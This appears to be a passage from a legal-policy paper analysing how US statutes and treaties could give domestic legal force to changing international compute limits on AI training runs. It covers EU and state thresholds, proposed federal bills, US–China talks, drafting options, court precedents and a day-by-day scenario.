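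The draft suggests technology that would let the council switch chips off remotely if it cannot verify that their owner is complying. The United States would have to agree to each shutdown, but a president who consented to disabling the chips of a company that had broken no American law would have a weak legal position under *Youngstown*, the steel mills case.

### The compute thresholds already in domestic law

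Several legislatures have already written compute thresholds into law. Developers who exceed them must assess risks and disclose information, but they may still train their models.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have improved. It does so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, which takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months.

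This system is flexible by legislative standards, but the objection period alone would outlast an emergency cut under either MIRI draft. The Commission also cannot change the legal consequences of reaching the compute threshold, only the threshold itself. EU law lets delegated acts change only the non-essential parts of a statute, so the Commission could not use one to replace a duty to manage risks with a ban on training.

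California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Only the state legislature can change the compute threshold. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, taking account of thresholds in international standards. A treaty body's decision could therefore influence the recommendation without having legal force in California. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also sets its 10^26 threshold in the statute, so changing it appears to require the state legislature too.

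| Law | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The state legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Apparently the state legislature |

The company's run of 5×10^23 FLOP is one-twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/200 of the two American thresholds. None of these laws refers to a treaty body's decisions on compute, and no federal statute limits training computation. If the United States joined one of the MIRI treaties and Congress did nothing else, the company would be in the first row of the table of four cases.

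### The September 2026 bill and the talks with China

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a federal AI bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. People who violated or evaded either measure could face up to 20 years in prison.

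The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as matching or exceeding people across a broad range of tasks, and gives no compute figure. Whether the company could do its run during the pause would depend on what counts as "advanced" development. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but that would not make their future limits part of American law. If the new agency had power to set compute limits by rule, it could adopt a treaty body's lower limit, but nothing in the summary suggests that it would have to.

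Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Talks between the United States and China are at an even earlier stage. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed at a summit later that month to meet again in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and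 benefits".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November, before a meeting of the US and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen, that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

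The announced terms contain no compute limit and no body with power to set one, so American courts and agencies have nothing to apply. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage route to their agreement. The second stage includes secure channels between the two governments, the third includes negotiations on a training ban, and the fourth includes the agreement itself.

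## Ways to write law that gives later threshold changes force

Congress could ban any training run above whatever limit is in force under an AI treaty. Changes to the limit would then take effect quickly in American law, but the statute would invite most of the constitutional objections to international delegation. Congress can add conditions that make the statute easier to defend, but most of them delay each change or let part of the federal government refuse it, and a refusal would put the United States in breach of the treaty.

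Courts have upheld domestic laws with conditions similar to some of these, but no court has ruled on any of these conditions in a case about an international limit on computation. Any prediction of how courts would treat a compute statute is therefore an inference from similar cases.

Three recent AI bills in Congress offer little to copy, because none would let an agency lower a compute threshold on its own to follow an international decision. Under the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, the Commerce Department could only recommend changes to a threshold of 10^26 operations. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has the same threshold. It would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The FRONTIER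 Act would let a Commerce official raise the compute threshold by rule, but not lower it, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

### A range in the statute

Congress could fix the highest and lowest numbers itself:

> No person may train a model using more than 10^24 FLOP, or more than any lower limit, down to 10^22 FLOP, that is in force under the treaty.

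The tariff statute in *J. W. Hampton* had a similar feature, since the president could change a duty by no more than half of the rate Congress had set. A range would help against both the nondelegation and the major questions objections, because Congress would have voted for both the lowest and the highest number. The Court held in 2025 that a delegation doesn't need a numerical cap, so a range is optional extra protection. A range also stops the treaty body from raising the limit above the figure Congress accepted.

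A range causes no delay, but it works only until the threshold reaches the floor. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a floor of 10^23 would last about two years and one month, and a floor of 10^22 about twice as long. Congress would have to vote again to go any lower, which some legislators would consider an advantage.

### An interim rule from an American agency

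A duty like EPA's under the ozone statute would work much faster with a deadline:

> Within two days of notice of a lower limit, the Secretary of Commerce shall issue an interim rule that matches that limit. The rule takes effect on publication, and the Secretary shall take comments afterwards.

Drug law provides the best precedent. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Touby v. United States* (1991), officials typically needed 6 to 12 months to add a dangerous new drug to the schedules of controlled substances. Traffickers used that time to sell slightly altered drugs that no schedule covered. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General add a drug temporarily after 30 days' notice, without the usual hearing. The DEA issued such a notice for MDMA (ecstasy) on 31 May 1985, and its order took effect on 1 July (*United States v. Emerson*).

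A compute statute would have to work even faster. It should expressly waive the comment period and the 30-day wait, because a later statute can displace the Administrative Procedure Act's procedures only if it does so expressly. An agency that relied instead on the exceptions for good cause or foreign affairs would invite a lawsuit over whether they applied.

The interim rule largely resolves the appointments objection because a Senate-confirmed official signs it. A company could still argue that the signature is only a formality if the official has to sign. Congress could meet that argument by letting the secretary refuse on limited grounds, such as when the new threshold is outside the statutory range or the treaty body broke its own procedure. That would probably be enough, though no court has decided the point.

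The secretary might also miss the deadline. Congress dealt with this risk in a 1984 hazardous waste law, which barred certain wastes from landfills if EPA failed to set treatment standards in time. A compute statute could likewise apply the treaty's limit automatically on the third day. But this would bring back the original problem, because the limit would bind companies without any American official having acted.

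### A condition that the United States voted for the change

> A lower limit has effect under this Act only if the representative of the United States voted for it or the Secretary of State has accepted it in writing.

No American statute appears to contain exactly this condition. The ship-pollution statute comes close because it excludes amendments to which the United States has formally objected, and that exclusion helped the government in *Alaska v. Kerry*. An affirmative vote is stronger evidence of American consent than a failure to object, and it gives voters someone to hold responsible. The Senate should confirm the representative, to avoid a dispute about the appointment.

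The clause's second half, which allows written acceptance, matters for AI. Under the US–China draft, the Director-General makes an emergency cut without any vote, so a statute that required a vote would give the cut no domestic effect during its 30 days. The United States could accept the cut in writing within a few hours. The condition is a bigger drawback under the other draft treaty, the book draft, because other countries can outvote the United States. The limit would then bind the country internationally but have no force in domestic law.

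This clause restrains foreign governments but not the president, who could agree to a limit that Congress would never have passed, so it works best with a range.

### A waiting period, as for nuclear cooperation

> A lower limit takes effect 60 days after the president sends it to Congress, unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act uses this method for agreements to share civilian nuclear technology. The president first consults two congressional committees for at least 30 days and supplies an assessment of whether the agreement could help spread nuclear weapons. Agreements covering all but the smallest reactors then go before Congress for 60 days and can take effect if Congress does nothing. A fast-track rule gives the committees 45 days to report a resolution before they lose control of it.

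Until 1985, the two houses could block an agreement by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. That year, two years after *INS v. Chadha*, Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who has just negotiated a limit will probably veto any resolution against it, so opponents need two-thirds of both houses to block it during the waiting period.

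Under Section 123, an agreement must normally contain nine guarantees, such as a promise not to use the material in explosives. If the president waives one of them, the agreement takes effect only if Congress votes for it. A compute statute could similarly let threshold cuts within the range take effect unless Congress objected, but require Congress to approve any cut that goes below it.

The main drawback is a delay that is hard to predict. The 60 days must be days of "continuous session", which the Congressional Research Service explains as excluding any recess of more than three days by either house. If a Congress ends before the 60 days are complete, the count starts again. For one agreement submitted in 2008, the Congressional Research Service (2008) calculated that the period could end as early as 11 August if both houses held brief formal sessions during their breaks, but might have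 to restart in January 2009 if they took their planned recesses. Counting calendar days would avoid this uncertainty, but legislators would lose time whenever they were away.

Congress can also delay the domestic effects of an agreement it has allowed. In 1985 it let a nuclear agreement with China go ahead but barred export licences until the president had certified that several conditions were met and Congress had been in session for another 30 days, according to the U.S. Code.

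### Emergency changes that expire

> An emergency limit ends after 30 days. The Secretary may not renew it, or issue a similar one on the same grounds, unless the treaty's council has approved it.

The temporary drug orders in *Touby* also had an expiry date, but the Supreme Court relied mainly on the findings that the Attorney General had to make. The time limit helped on a narrower point, because it meant that the ban on directly challenging a temporary order postponed review for no more than 18 months.

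The second sentence of the clause closes a gap in both AI drafts, which don't forbid the Director-General from reissuing a cut that has lapsed. Without that sentence, a company could face one 30-day emergency after another, and a court might well conclude that the limit was effectively permanent. But the sentence could also put the United States in breach if the Director-General reissued a lapsed cut.

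### Direct effect through the treaty

Negotiators could try to bind companies without a statute. The treaty would need a rule addressed to people, not governments:

> No person shall conduct a training run above the limit in the annex, as the council or the Director-General may change it. National courts shall apply each change from the day of its publication.

The Senate's resolution of consent should then declare that this article is self-executing "including as to limits adopted after this date", and the treaty should state who may sue.

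The wording would satisfy *Medellín*, but the constitutional objections would remain at full strength. Other governments would also have to accept the text, including those whose constitutions don't give treaties direct effect.

The Atomic Energy Act contains a more modest alternative. Since 1954, any provision of the Act has had no force "to the extent and during the time" that it conflicts with a later international arrangement. The Act defines these arrangements as treaties and agreements that Congress has approved. The clause only suspends conflicting provisions, which regain force if the arrangement ends. It doesn't impose a new duty on anybody, so it could not stop a training run.

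### Screening, as for trade rulings

The most cautious model is the Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994, which brought the United States into the World Trade Organization (WTO). *World Trade Organization (WTO) Decisions and Their Effect in U.S. Law* (Grimmett, 2011) explains that a WTO ruling that conflicts with federal law has no domestic effect until Congress or the executive acts.

Section 129 of that Act, in the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties*, governs what the executive does. Suppose a WTO panel finds that the Commerce Department calculated an anti-dumping duty in a way that breaks the rules:

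1. The US Trade Representative consults the department and the congressional committees.
2. If the Trade Representative asks in writing, the department has 180 days to issue a new decision that fits the ruling. Affected companies can comment first.
3. The Trade Representative consults the committees again.
4. The Trade Representative "may" tell the department to apply the new decision, in whole or in part.
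5. The new decision covers only goods that enter the country on or after that date.

In *Corus Staal v. Department of Commerce* (2005), a federal appeals court refused to overturn a duty because of a WTO ruling that had not gone through this process. A compute statute on the same pattern would read:

> A lower limit has no effect until the Secretary, after consulting Congress, directs in writing that it shall apply, and it applies only to training runs that begin after that date.

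This approach meets almost every objection, because an American official makes the final choice. But it would be nearly useless in an emergency. A 30-day cut would end five months before the 180 days were up, and an official who disliked the cut could never issue the direction at all.

| Clause | Delay to an emergency cut | What courts have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Range in the statute | None | *Hampton* upheld a tariff law with a range |
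| Interim rule | Days | *Touby* upheld temporary drug orders |
| American vote or acceptance | Hours, or for ever if refused | A trial court dismissed a challenge to a system with a right to object |
| Waiting period | Longer than the cut lasts | *Chadha*: one house alone cannot block |
| Expiry | None | *Touby* upheld a law with an expiry date |
| Direct effect | None | *Medellín* left it open |
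| Screening | Up to six months or more | *Corus Staal*: unadopted rulings don't bind |

### Approval as a treaty or by statute

An Article II treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators attend, while a statute needs a majority in the House and usually 60 senators to end debate. Either can commit the United States internationally, but they differ in how well they support the domestic effect of later changes.

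McGinnis argues that international delegations with direct domestic force require a treaty. He accepts that modern practice generally treats treaties and congressional-executive agreements as interchangeable, but he sees an exception where the treaty power allows something that Congress's other powers don't. The standard example is *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which let the federal government protect migratory birds under a treaty even if Congress could not have done so without one. McGinnis thinks international delegations fall under the same exception. He also thinks the Senate's two-thirds rule was meant to control the kind of continuous foreign involvement in American affairs that these delegations bring.

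No court has adopted this view. When opponents of the North American trade agreement argued in 2001 that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court held that judges could not decide the question. That ruling makes a challenge to the form of approval harder to win, although a court might be more willing to hear one from a company facing penalties than from a union opposed to a trade deal.

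The *Holland* point matters less for AI than for migratory birds, since Congress can almost certainly regulate large commercial training runs under its power over interstate commerce. A statute is also needed to create a crime or fund an agency, because a treaty can do neither. Galbraith observes more generally that constitutional limits now constrain how the United States carries out its international commitments more than how it makes them.

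The safest course is therefore to use both a treaty and a statute, as the United States did for chemical weapons. The Senate approves the treaty, and Congress passes a statute that names later changes and sets conditions on them. This satisfies both McGinnis's test and the demand for a clear statement, but the two-thirds vote lets 34 senators block the agreement. If supporters can't find 67 votes, a single bill could approve and implement the agreement, as the Uruguay Round Agreements Act did. The interim rule then matters more, because it avoids giving the treaty body's decisions direct domestic force.

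The statute should take effect on the day the treaty binds the United States. It should also cover what happens if the treaty ends. If the statute banned runs above "the limit in force under the treaty" and a president withdrew from the treaty, companies could argue that no limit remained.

### Criminal penalties and unfinished training runs

The Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, and courts require that a person could have known what the law prohibited. Neither rule prevents a fast cut, but both affect how Congress should write the offence:

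> A person commits an offence by knowingly continuing a training run above a lowered limit more than 72 hours after receiving notice of that limit.

Under federal law, an agency can generally enforce a regulation against someone who doesn't know about it only after filing it for public inspection at the Office of the Federal Register. For AI, the government could also notify developers directly. Both drafts require advance reports of any training run above 10^22 FLOP, so officials would already know who was training near the limit. Civil penalties and court orders could apply from the time of notice. The 2025 Senate bill would fine developers who break its rules at least $1 million a day, which would strongly deter violations even without prison terms.

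Defendants also need a chance to contest the limit. In *Touby*, the government conceded that someone facing drug charges could challenge the temporary order as a defence, and the Court agreed. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, thought this chance was essential to the result. A compute statute should let a defendant argue that the secretary had no power to issue the rule. Judges could hardly assess the Director-General's reasons, which may rest on secret intelligence from another country, so the secretary should have to make a written finding that the lower limit addresses a serious risk, as the Attorney General must for a drug. Such a finding would also help if a later court held that crimes need stricter guidance from Congress, a question *Touby* left open.

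Runs already under way are harder to legislate for. Congress could exempt any run that was legal when it started, as section 129 does for goods already imported, but that exemption would breach the US–China draft by Scher and colleagues. Under the draft, a country that discovers a run above the limit must halt it, and the run may resume only with the approval of the treaty's technical body. The draft makes no exception for runs that began lawfully.

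A better clause would make the company stop training and save the partly trained model under supervision. It would punish nobody for computation done before the notice, and the company could resume if the cut lapsed. The company might claim compensation for a government taking of its property. That claim looks weak for a 30-day pause, since the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. It would be stronger if the cut became permanent and the unfinished model was worthless.

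### Two combinations, day by day

Suppose the Director-General cuts the limit from 10^24 to 3.3×10^23 FLOP for 30 days. On the day of the cut (day 0), an American company starts a six-day run of 5×10^23 FLOP.

The statute designed for speed combines a threshold range, an interim rule within two days, direct notice to developers and automatic expiry. Under the statute designed for legislative control, the United States must vote for the change, which must then sit before Congress for 60 days. This statute leaves out the earlier consultation that section 123 requires.

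| Day | Built for speed | Built for legislative control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cut binds the United States but not yet the company | Same |
| 1 | The secretary checks the range and makes a finding | Nothing happens, because nobody has voted |
| 2 | The secretary issues the rule and notifies the company, which is now bound | The company is not bound |
| 4 | The run reaches 3.3×10^23 and must stop | The run continues |
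| 5 | Knowingly continuing becomes a crime | The run continues |
| 6 | The model is unfinished | The company finishes the run lawfully |
| 30 | The rule ends unless both governments approve the cut | If both approve, the president sends the cut to Congress |
| 75 | The rule still applies if both approved | Committees must have reported any resolution |
| 90 | The rule still applies if both approved | New runs are bound, unless Congress has enacted a resolution |

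The company's position depends on when it started. If it had begun three days earlier, it would have used about 4.2×10^23 FLOP by day 2 and would have to stop as soon as the notice arrived.

Under the speed statute, the United States is in breach for two days. Under the control statute, it is in breach for the full 30 days if the cut lapses, and for 90 if both governments keep it, or longer if Congress takes a recess. The emergency cut itself never binds the company under the control statute. That statute would be easier to defend in court, but the speed statute probably has a good chance too, because an American official makes a finding within limits that Congress set.

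Congress could use the fast procedure for emergency cuts and the waiting period for lasting ones. To avoid a gap when the emergency rule ended after day 30, the president would have to send Congress the proposed lasting limit on day 0, and the wait would have to be 30 calendar days instead of 60 days of session. But opponents would then have only a month to get a resolution through both houses and overcome a veto, so Congress would give up most of the control that the waiting period was meant to provide.
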